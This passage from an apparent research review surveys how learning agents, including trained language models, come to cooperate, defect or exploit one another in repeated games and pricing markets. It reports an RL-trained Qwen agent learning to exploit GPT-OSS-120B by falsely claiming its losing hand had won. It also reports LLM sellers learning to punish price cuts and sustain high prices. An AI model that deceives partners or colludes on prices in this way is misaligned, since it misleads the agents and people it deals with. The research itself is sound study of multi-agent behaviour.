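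The A2C results gave weaker support for the last stage. Two A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later went back to mutual defection. The A2C extorter also earned more than the PPI one, at about 1.25 per round. Its play was irregular, which Weis and colleagues interpret as a complex adversarial strategy. The extorter may have exploited a quirk of the frozen network that another learning agent wouldn't necessarily share.

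Weis and colleagues prove that PPI training has at least one resting point under certain continuity assumptions. At such a point, no small change to an agent's network would improve its predictions of the games that the agents' own policies produce. The proof doesn't show that training reaches such a point or that the agents cooperate there.

### How much depends on the training partners

In each of these mixed groups, the researchers chose partners that gave an agent a reason to respond to others. Lu and colleagues started with only naive learners as partners and gradually removed them. Meulemans and colleagues made 75% of partners naive in their experiments with neural networks, and Weis and colleagues used random memory-one players for half of the games. None of these agents has a reward for cooperating, but the choice of partners helps determine whether self-interested training leads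 to cooperation.

The payoffs affect how useful a random pool is. In the running example, one in eight random reactive strategies rewards cooperation. If b were 1.25 instead of 2, only one in 50 would. An agent could then do well against almost the whole pool by always defecting, and would have much less reason to learn to tell its opponents apart. Full memory-one strategies don't follow this simple threshold, but any pool where few players reward cooperation would have the same problem. A pool with many unconditional cooperators wouldn't help either, because the best reply to them is also to defect.

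The length of the game could matter too. Games in Weis and colleagues' experiments always last 100 rounds, so by backward induction two perfectly rational players would defect throughout. They fix the length to keep the computation manageable, and consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no known end. A larger network might learn to count the rounds, and cooperation could then break down from the last round backward.

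## What training does to language-model agents

A language model starts learning a repeated game with habits from human writing, not a random policy, and reinforcement learning then changes those habits. To play, the model reads a prompt that gives the rules, the payoffs and the earlier moves, then writes the name of its next move. Many models cooperate from the first round without any training in the game.

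Training changes a language model's weights in response to its payoffs, as it changed the earlier learners' policies. Prompting leaves the weights fixed, so a prompted model's behaviour shows only where training would start.

### How much models cooperate before training

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 prompted models from seven developers. In the main version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and the cooperator 0. The prompt announced ten rounds and gave the moves neutral letters, such as J and F. These are some of the cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games:

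| Developer | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 56.2% |
| Anthropic | two Claude Haiku models 39–40%, four Claude Sonnet and Opus models 69–72% |

Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's Mini models and rose with each generation of Google's Flash models. A developer who switches to a newer model may therefore start training from a very different level of cooperation.

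The percentages allow only a rough comparison between models. Nine of the larger models, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude Sonnet and Opus models, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always-defect, with one trial per combination. The other 16 also played each other, so part of the gap may come from differences in opponents.

Affonso also measured how each model responded to its partner's last move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected, a reciprocity of 0.88. In the running example, a gradient learner would gain by cooperating with such a partner. GPT-5 Nano's reciprocity was 0.01, so a learner would gain by defecting against it. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22.2%) than after its partner cooperated (14.3%), which rewards a partner for defecting.

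Backward induction predicts defection in the last round of a game with a known end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for the Claude models, partly because they mention fairness in their written reasoning, but also says they may not apply backward induction.

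A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of the strategy it follows. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found that several prompted models wrote about price wars or retaliation when they set prices against a rival, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated when the rival cut its price.

### When "Cooperate" becomes "Circle"

A prompted model's cooperation can depend largely on what the moves are called. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four models each play 50 rounds against a copy of themselves, answering with only a move and no reasoning. They then changed the prompt in stages. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

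| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, moves still "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with every payoff x changed to 2x + 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the moves had their usual names. With the new names, they mixed cooperation and defection, although the incentives were the same. Llama-3-8B, by contrast, nearly always defected in the named prisoner's dilemma but cooperated about half the time when the same payoffs were described neutrally.

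The averages under the new names come from a few runs that varied widely. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos made the models always pick their most likely answer, Qwen2.5-72B still cooperated in every Circle-and-Square round, while Qwen2.5-32B cooperated in 8% of rounds. They also generated six social dilemmas with random payoffs and randomly assigned the two shape names to the moves. In these games, the three larger models cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds.

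Measurements inside Llama-3-8B also suggest that the names of the moves affect its choice. At each of the model's 32 layers, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos calculated which move it would favour if it had to answer from that layer. With the usual names, the probability of cooperating rose to about 95% at layer 30, and the last layer reduced it to 39%. With "Circle" and "Square", this late rise disappeared. They report that the pattern was present before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, so the model probably acquired it from its original training text.

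But models can cooperate without these words. Affonso's prompts used only letters, with the letter pairs and their order randomised, and some models still cooperated about 70% of the time. Gao and Raffo (2026) called the moves Blue and Yellow in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, and Qwen 2.5 7B chose Blue, the cooperative move, in all 100 rounds. However, Blue was always the cooperative move and always came first in the prompt, so a model biased towards the first option would have behaved the same way.

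### Post-training before any game

Developers usually post-train a language model before releasing it. They fine-tune it on example answers, then adjust it further using preferences or rewards. This can change how it plays even before it trains against another agent.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of open models from seven families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, after pretraining, after fine-tuning and after the last stage of training. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. In a three-player donation game where models could see up to 40 earlier rounds, the pretrained versions cooperated in about 54% of moves, the fine-tuned versions in 14%, and the final versions in 10%.

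The pretrained models' 54% cooperation rate may not reflect a habit of cooperating. Choosing at random would also give about half, and their average rate hardly changed as the total benefit of a donation fell from 2.4 to 1.1 times its cost.

Seeing more of the past can reduce cooperation too. *The Memory Curse* (2026), which named the effect, tested seven prompted models that could see between 0 and 80 earlier rounds. Liu and colleagues found that post-training makes the effect stronger. Increasing the visible history from 2 rounds to 40 lowered average cooperation over six games by about 1 percentage point in pretrained models, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 points after the last stage of post-training. They suggest that models may answer defection with defection and then be slow to resume cooperating, so their copies see more defections and respond to those in turn.

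### Three games for trained models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models that start out cooperative stay cooperative during reinforcement learning, in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

- **Repeated prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs were the same as in Affonso's main version. The moves were called A and B, and the prompt didn't name the game.
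- **Split No-Comm.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both can see all the values. At least one type is worth more to one agent than to the other.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two agents divide ten coins. Each gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand. Coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want. They see each other's hands and requests before the next round.

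If the agents together request more than is available, they receive shares in proportion to their requests. In Trust-and-Split, two agents that both ask for all ten coins get five each. Those five are worth 50 to one agent and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the agent with the losing hand asks for none and the other takes all ten, they average 50.

The losing agent gives up 5 points by stepping aside, and the other gains 50. The gain is ten times the loss, compared with twice in the running example, where one agent gives up 1 and the other gains 2. The roles change from round to round, so both agents can benefit if each steps aside when it has the losing hand. They can do this only if they report their hands honestly.

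### Ordinary training leads to greed

Piche and colleagues first trained each model against itself, rewarding each player only for its own points. They used multi-agent group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares games within a group. Games in a group share the same random draws, such as the sequence of hands. The baseline for each move is the average payoff from the same point onwards in the group's other games.

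Using the same draws in each game removes much of the luck from the comparison. An agent that keeps getting losing hands in Trust-and-Split will earn little however well it plays, but its payoff is compared with payoffs from games with the same hands. With this group-relative baseline, there is also no need to train a separate network to predict payoffs.

After training, every model played greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' payoffs started above the mutual-defection payoff and fell gradually to it. In the two splitting games, Qwen models improved briefly before collapsing, while Llama and Gemma models started low and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands, but each asked for all the coins.

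Rewarding both agents for their combined points produced cooperation, but the resulting agents were easy to exploit. They averaged 49.9 with each other in Trust-and-Split. Against greedy agents, they averaged 17.5 while the greedy agents averaged 50.6.

### Advantage Alignment on a language model

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, which adds an opponent-shaping term to ordinary policy gradient. They kept the group-relative baseline and used a stored earlier version of the agent as the opponent in about half of the training games. Training requires both agents' rewards, but the trained agent plays with only the information available to any player.

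In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with an opponent that always cooperated. Against one that always defected, they lost only the first round, then switched to defection. The next table gives both agents' average payoffs per round in the other two games, over eight training runs. In Split No-Comm, the greedy and cooperative opponents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they were models, with the greedy ones trained to maximize their own points and the cooperative ones trained to maximize the combined points.

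| First agent, second agent | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperative, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperative | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment, both | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |

Against greedy opponents, the agents gave away very little. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, which tit-for-tat never does.

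The averages combine successful and failed runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended at the greedy payoff. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. In the poorly performing runs, the models' language gradually broke down, and the models stopped following the required answer format. When the researchers trained Olmo3 7B Instruct with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down.

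Removing parts of the method, with three runs for each test, showed what each part contributed:

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| No earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group-relative baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents became greedy in every run. The baseline made the most difference in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and free-form messages make payoffs especially variable. It makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because only the agents' choices are random there and all games already share the same conditions.

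Instructions alone worked less well. When Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it roughly did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but similar prompts didn't produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

### Training an agent to exploit a fixed model

A stronger test is to train a new agent to beat a finished one. Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, whose weights they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the new agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. It sometimes claimed that it should get the coins because scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Another agent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, but that experiment had only one run. Both fixed models used low reasoning effort, so these results may not hold when they reason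 for longer.

On average across eight runs, the new agent learned to cooperate in Trust-and-Split when given the same training against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. Its learning rule was still selfish, but its partner now returned cooperation and punished greed.

### Steering another model's learning

In the experiments with fixed opponents, only one agent was learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one language model to influence another that was also learning. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and Shaper, which reward an agent for its results over the whole course of its partner's learning.

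Both agents used gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They played five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updated its weights after each episode to raise its own payoff, while the shaper updated only after all five. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The shaper could therefore detect changes in the opponent without access to its weights or learning rule.

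The table shows payoffs per round after training, averaged over five runs for the shaping experiments and five or ten for the pairs of naive learners.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

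In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The shaper earned close to the maximum, and its opponent earned far less than it could have guaranteed by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and finally reduced it further. An opponent that almost always cooperates rarely learns what defecting would earn, which may help explain why it remained exploited.

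In the stag hunt and the game in the last row, the same influence benefited the opponent. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on the worse equilibrium of the stag hunt, whereas every pair with a shaper reached the better one. In the last game, the shaper got 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, more than the 4 it could get by defecting against a cooperator, so it no longer faced a dilemma. The result shows that a shaper can teach cooperation when mutual cooperation gives it the highest payoff, but not that selfish shapers will cooperate.

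Several controls support the claim that the shaper influenced learning:

- **Extra information alone.** A naive learner that could see the outcome counts for the current episode still ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.
- **Different starting habits.** By changing the letters for the moves, the researchers chose opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper averaged at least 3.95 against all three.
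- **Different prompts.** Presenting the payoffs as a table reduced the shaper's average to 3.50 and raised the opponent's to 0.53. Listing the moves in reverse order gave 3.99 and 0.02, but the shaper needed an added incentive to explore.

In Chicken, the naive learner's apparent advantage with the extra information came from the models' starting habits. The learner averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, but after the researchers changed the letters for the opponent's moves, it averaged 1.00 to the opponent's 3.00.

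Garcia Segura and colleagues paired shapers only with naive learners, so they did not test whether two language-model shapers would learn to cooperate, as two M-FOS agents did.

### The rival during training and the moves a model tries

Tran and Yu studied small language models that learned to set prices. To test whether one seller would punish another's price cut, they copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and measured the other seller's response.

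Before training, Qwen3-0.6B set prices far above the most profitable joint price and did not respond to its rival. Its prices looked extremely cooperative, but it earned only 13% of the competitive profit. What it learned in training depended on which rival it trained against. The table shows how the model from the first training run with each rival behaved when paired with a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Price with a copy | Response to a 10% cut | Effect on the seller that cut |
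|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Close to competitive | None | No clear gain or loss |
| Tit-for-tat | About twice the cost | None | Gains |
| A seller that often undercuts | About twice the cost | Matches the cut | Loses |

The model trained against tit-for-tat learned to avoid punishment but not to punish. The model trained against the undercutting seller learned to copy price cuts, because the rival soon returned to a high price. As a side effect, two copies of this model enforced high prices on each other. This happened in only four of nine runs, and even then, price cuts of up to 5% were profitable. Both high-price outcomes disappeared when the agents did not value future profits.

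In earlier work by Weis and colleagues, the choice of partners had a similar effect on small sequence models, which defected when they trained only against one another. Tran and Yu's models had the further problem that they rarely tried some useful moves. For example, a short price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting and earned more than matching its cuts. Each Qwen3-0.6B run tried the low price this required only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut, and none learned to use it.

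Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of a language model's responses with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen that response itself. The model learned the tactic in all four runs, but in three of them it used the tactic only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it. Without this help, 49 of 50 Q-learners with tables of action values found the price war when they had 30 times as much experience as the language models, but only one of 50 found it with the same amount.

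### The size of the trained models

The trained models are far smaller than the largest models that researchers have tested with prompts.

| Training study | Size of the models that learned | Opponents during training |
|---|---|---|
| Piche and colleagues | 4–8 billion parameters | Copies, earlier versions or fixed models |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | About 2 billion | Another learning model |
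| Tran and Yu | 0.6–4 billion | Copies or programmed rivals |

All three studies trained only small sets of added weights, called adapters, and left the original network unchanged. Even so, one of Piche and colleagues' Trust-and-Split runs took about 48 hours on a high-end graphics processor. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano were exploited, but they played only as fixed opponents, so the results don't show what they would learn if they could adapt.

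Larger models might start with better habits or explore more useful moves, but size alone may not be enough. Tran and Yu found that untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters chose the price war in at most 1.5% of their responses.

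## Whether learned cooperation lasts

Agents can learn to cooperate and later stop. A small change in their policies might gradually lead them back to defection, newcomers with other strategies might earn higher payoffs, or an owner might replace an agent's learning rule with a more profitable one.

### Generous tit-for-tat after a small push

Generous tit-for-tat has a degree of reciprocity of exactly c/b, so every strategy earns the same payoff against it. When all agents play it, every payoff gradient is zero, so no agent's policy changes.

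Wolfe and Plotkin's Theorem 2 covers populations in which every learner has the highest possible p, but forgiveness (q) may vary. They prove that learning can stop in these populations only if every learner plays generous tit-for-tat, since the slope in q must be zero for all of them. An opponent pushes a learner's q up if the opponent's reciprocity is above c/b, and down if it is below. Less forgiving learners respond more strongly to highly reciprocal opponents, so two learners with different values of q can't both have a slope of zero. The theorem requires c/b to be below 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate. It doesn't establish whether learners return to generous tit-for-tat after a disturbance.

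In the running example, identical learners end in mutual defection if they start more than ½ away from tit-for-tat. Generous tit-for-tat, at (1, ½), is exactly ½ away, on the edge of defection's basin of attraction.

If all the learners become slightly less forgiving, their reciprocity rises above 1/2, they gain by cooperating more, and q rises back. If they all become slightly more forgiving, their reciprocity drops below 1/2 and they gain by cooperating less. They mostly use p because their partners nearly always cooperate, so p falls faster than q. With an error rate of 0.001, it at first falls about 500 times as fast, which lowers their reciprocity further.

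Wolfe and Plotkin's proof that such a population never returns assumes that its learners share one strategy and one learning rate η, and that ηb is at most (1 − c/b)², which means a learning rate of at most 0.125 in the running example. In their simulation, raising everyone's q by one millionth sent a population with equal learning rates towards defection.

They also tested less uniform disturbances. In each test, they started 250 learners at generous tit-for-tat and moved a random share of them, from 1% to 100%, by up to 0.01 in independent random directions. They ran 500 populations with equal learning rates and 500 with unequal ones. No learner returned to the highest p when rates were equal, but every learner did when rates were unequal, because slow learners kept a high p during the decline and later drew the others back.

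This test counts a population as recovered when p returns to its maximum, but q can take much longer to settle. To estimate how long, Wolfe and Plotkin took 125 learners from the end of their main simulation, multiplied their learning rates by 100 and ran 10 billion more updates. The learners came very close to generous tit-for-tat but did not reach it exactly.

Opponent shaping can protect cooperation in an isolated pair, which has no slow learners to rely on. Adrian Hutter tested this in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, starting pairs of agents close to conditional cooperation. Cooperation between naive learners began to decline after a few hundred steps, while agents using LOLA, an opponent-shaping method, still cooperated after 1,000. LOLA's shaping term counteracts the drift towards unconditional cooperation that occurs in naive learners.

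### How unconditional cooperators let defectors in

The same drift can undermine a whole population of tit-for-tat players. If nobody makes mistakes, unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other and earn the same, so the share of unconditional cooperators can grow by chance. In the running example, both types earn 1 per round, while a rare defector earns 2 against each unconditional cooperator and almost nothing against tit-for-tat. The defector earns more than they do once unconditional cooperators make up more than half of the population, or more than 1 − c/b in general.

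Mistakes replace this slow drift with a strong push. The table gives each player's long-run payoff in the running example when 1% of moves are mistakes.

| Player | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Always-cooperate | 0.97 | 0.99 | −0.97 |
| Always-defect | 0.03 | 1.97 | 0.01 |

Among tit-for-tat players, an unconditional cooperator earns almost twice as much as the others because it doesn't prolong retaliation. Unconditional cooperators spread until only about 2% of the population plays tit-for-tat. A defector then averages 1.93 while everyone else averages 0.99, so defectors take over. Tit-for-tat can return if chance lifts its share above about 2%, since its players earn 0.50 from one another.

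Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak found this cycle in 2005, in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*. They modelled finite populations in which successful strategies spread and rare mutations introduce other strategies. The populations moved from always-defect to tit-for-tat, then to always-cooperate and back to always-defect, without ever settling. Under some conditions they spent nearly all their time playing tit-for-tat, so a population that keeps cycling can still cooperate most of the time. According to Wolfe and Plotkin, Imhof and Nowak found similar cycles in 2010 when players could use any reactive strategy.

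Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient learners don't cycle like this, and their swings around generous tit-for-tat become smaller over time. This is partly because a gradient learner changes its policy in small steps, while a mutation can introduce a strategy that always defects at any moment. The cycles therefore seem more relevant to agents whose developers copy the most successful ones and regularly add new designs.

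### Whether any strategy can keep out every newcomer

Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum argued in 1987 that no pure strategy, one that makes no random choices, can resist every possible group of newcomers. They assumed that players make no mistakes, that the game is likely enough to continue, and that several kinds of newcomer can arrive together.

The argument uses newcomers that behave like the existing players except when they meet a rare third strategy. Suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat, and a few players arrive who defect in the first round and then copy their opponent's previous move. Against one of these, a tit-for-tat player ends up alternating defections with it and averages 0.5 in the running example. A newcomer who defects only after two defections in a row ignores the first defection, so both then cooperate and average close to 1. The newcomer also does as well as tit-for-tat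 against the other cooperators, so it becomes more common.

Joseph Farrell and Roger Ware extended the result in 1989 to strategies that mix a finite number of pure ones, and Lorberbaum extended it to all strategies in 1994. But Boyd showed in 1989 that mistakes can make a strategy stable. If players sometimes make mistakes, every situation comes up occasionally, so a newcomer that responds differently in any of them can no longer spread by earning the same payoff as the established strategy.

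Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak objected in 1997 that the original standard was too strict, because a strategy that can't keep every newcomer out may still hold its place if enough players use it. They found that strategies that never defect first but retaliate need the smallest share of the population to hold their place.

Trained agents can have the same weakness once they cooperate in every round, because training no longer maintains their answers to defection.

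### Cooperation that begins with defection

A recent model blocks the drift towards unconditional cooperation by changing the rules of the game. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, each player commits to a sequence of m moves and, after playing it, repeats the last move forever. Two partners continue through their sequences as long as their moves match. When the moves differ, both partners collect that round's payoffs and restart their sequences. Sequences that earn more than average spread through a large population.

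A cooperative sequence is stable only if it begins with enough mutual defection, called a hazing period. Suppose patient players in the running example defect once and then cooperate. A player who defects again in round two earns 0 and then 2. Repeatedly returning to the beginning and doing this earns an average of 1 per round, the same as cooperating. With two opening defections, the same strategy earns 0, 0 and 2, an average of 0.67, which is less than cooperating earns.

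An unconditional cooperator can't drift into this population, because it cooperates in the first round while its partner defects. The game then restarts every round, and the cooperator loses 1 each time. Any other sequence also leads to restarts and earns less than the population's sequence. The paper proves that, as a result, small disturbances to a stable sequence shrink exponentially.

Populations also become more likely to reach cooperation as sequences get longer. For very patient players in the running example, the paper's formula implies that always-defect can take over in at most 1/(m − 1) of all starting populations, where m is the number of moves in a sequence. This limit is a half for three moves and a sixth for seven. But populations don't usually settle on the cooperative sequence with the highest payoff. Sequences with longer hazing periods have larger basins of attraction,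 and the basin of the highest-payoff sequence shrinks as m grows.

Accidental restarts limit these gains. If a game restarts by accident after 10% of the rounds in which the moves match, the formula's upper limit on defection's share can't fall below 11%, however long the sequences are. If accidents happen half the time or more, no cooperative sequence is stable. The model also assumes that both players return to the start after a mismatch, so it doesn't show that agents would learn to do this.

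### Choosing a learning rule

An agent's owner might give up a cooperative learning rule if another rule earned more. Foerster and colleagues compared what different rules earned by pairing them in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent averages −1 per round under full cooperation and −2 under full defection. Second-order LOLA assumes that its partner uses ordinary LOLA. The table gives the average payoff of the agent named in each row.

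| Agent | Naive partner | LOLA partner | Second-order LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | Not reported |

An owner gains by switching an agent from naive learning to LOLA, whether the partner is a naive learner or a LOLA learner. The payoff rises from −1.99 to −1.28 with a naive partner and from −1.54 to −1.04 with a LOLA partner. Second-order LOLA earns less than ordinary LOLA against either partner, so owners have no reason to compete by making their agents' predictions ever more elaborate.

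Foerster and colleagues did not prove that LOLA is the best of all gradient-based rules, and they left open whether an opponent could exploit it through a broader search. Lu and colleagues later trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, and it exploited LOLA. An owner whose partner uses LOLA may therefore gain by switching to M-FOS. If both owners switch, cooperation can survive, since M-FOS agents can learn to cooperate with each other.

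Other games give owners worse incentives when they choose a learning rule. Hutter paired LOLA with Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) in the tandem game. Two SOS agents do better there than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent can exploit an SOS agent. The owners therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, because LOLA is the better choice for each whatever the other picks, yet both end up worse off than if they had both chosen SOS.

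### Transparent agents and the game of chicken

Hutter's main experiments use single-round games in which each agent can predict how the other will respond to it. To stop the agents from predicting each other forever, each must act without a prediction at least once in 1,000 times. An agent learns four probabilities:

- how often to use a prediction;
- how often to cooperate without one;
- how often to cooperate after predicting cooperation;
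- how often to cooperate after predicting defection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 40 and the other gets 0. In chicken, cooperating means swerving and defecting means driving straight. The payoffs are the same except that each agent gets −30 if neither swerves.

Each owner chooses their agent's look-ahead rate, but the actual learning rate is always 1. The next table shows what two LOLA agents earned after 1,000 steps.

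| Look-ahead rates | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 28.8 each | 22.5 each |
| 3 and 3 | 29.8 each | 21.2 each |
| 3 and 1 | 29.4, 29.6 | 33.0, 9.8 |
| 3 and 10 | 29.1, 28.7 | 39.4, 1.0 |
| 30 and 30 | 23.9 each | 19.7 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a rate of 3 is close to the best choice against every rate tested, and two agents that use it earn almost the full 30. A higher rate doesn't help an agent gain an advantage over its partner.

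In chicken, a rate of 3 is again a good choice for each owner, but it works by making the other agent swerve. When both owners choose it, their agents earn about 20 on average. Naive learners also average 20, because one always swerves and the other never does. If both agents swerved, each would earn 30.

Chicken can turn out even worse if the agents use the simpler first-order versions of LOLA or Stable Opponent Shaping with a high look-ahead rate. Each agent then expects the other to swerve, neither does, and both get −30. Stable Opponent Shaping was meant to avoid such overconfidence, but it doesn't prevent this outcome. It limits how far an agent can depart from its LookAhead step, and the agent already computes that step on the assumption that the other is about to swerve.

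In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can gain by making cooperation worthwhile for its partner, but in chicken, each owner wants the other's agent to swerve. Repetition helped somewhat in Hutter's experiments, where LOLA agents cooperated more often in repeated chicken than in the single-round game over a wide range of look-ahead rates.

### When selfish learning loses to fairness

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. Both kinds of learner try small random changes to a memory-one strategy. A selfish learner keeps changes that raise its own payoff. When the two players earn about the same, a fairness-mediated learner usually keeps changes that raise their total payoff. As the gap between their payoffs widens, it increasingly keeps changes that narrow the gap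 instead.

With b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6% of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation, but most pairs did when one learner used the fairness-mediated rule. If both begin by always defecting, their payoffs are equal but low, so the fairness-mediated learner starts to cooperate occasionally. The fairness part of its rule keeps it from cooperating unconditionally. Once this learner rewards cooperation strongly enough, the selfish learner gains by cooperating too.

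McAvoy and colleagues then let the more successful rule spread through a population. Which rule won depended on how many learning steps the players took before anyone compared payoffs:

- **Fewer than about 20 steps.** Selfish learning wins, although everyone would earn more with the fairness-mediated rule.
- **Between about 20 and 60 steps.** Whichever rule is common enough at the start wins.
- **More than about 60 steps.** The fairness-mediated rule takes over even if only one learner in 1,000 uses it at first.

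Under the fairness-mediated rule, owners who choose their agents' rewards still face the dilemma if they judge their agents early, but it disappears if they wait long enough for the partner to adapt.

Both parts of the rule, total payoff and fairness, are necessary. Learners that optimized only for the total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally while their partners defected. Those that optimized only for fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs, and combining fairness with their own payoff worked about as well as optimizing for their own payoff alone.

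Selfish learning can persist in games where it already produces a high average payoff. In the hero game, for example, one player must give up its preferred outcome for both to do well. Selfish learners reach the highest possible average in this game, so a fairer rule can't spread by earning more, even though selfish learners may share the payoff unfairly.

The fairness-mediated rule also requires each learner to know its partner's payoff. The evolutionary contest included only two rules, so it doesn't show whether fairness-mediated learners would compete successfully with M-FOS or another agent that learns to exploit its partner.

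### Agents that meet for the first time

Agents that cooperate with their training partners may fail to cooperate with new ones. Win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy Q-learners often learn, works well with a copy of itself. In the running example, two players using it average 0.97 per round when 1% of their moves are mistakes.

LOLA agents tend to learn tit-for-tat. With a partner who plays this strategy, a single slip starts a three-round cycle in which each player defects alone once and both defect once. The cycle repeats until another mistake happens to break it. In the long run, the two players cooperate in only half of all rounds and average 0.5 each.

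Tests of opponent shaping don't always pair agents from separate training runs. Zhao and colleagues tested POLA agents with each other and with a constant defector, but their main experiments didn't include such pairings. Aghajohari and colleagues went further and ran a Coin Game league with ten trained agents from each of LOQA, POLA and M-FOS. The LOQA agents' high average with one another comes from this league.

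LOQA agents normally train against copies of themselves, including stored earlier versions. Without either the copies or the stored versions, they cooperated less with one another and lost more to agents that always defect. Training with varied partners therefore seems to make them more reliable, although Aghajohari and colleagues did not find the copies or the stored versions essential.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar Coin Game league. Each score is an average over ten agents of one type paired with ten of another, with 32 games per pair. Pairing agents from separate runs tests cooperation between strangers better than pairing only agents that trained together. But an average can hide pairs that fail completely, and an owner whose agent will meet one particular stranger needs to know how often that happens.

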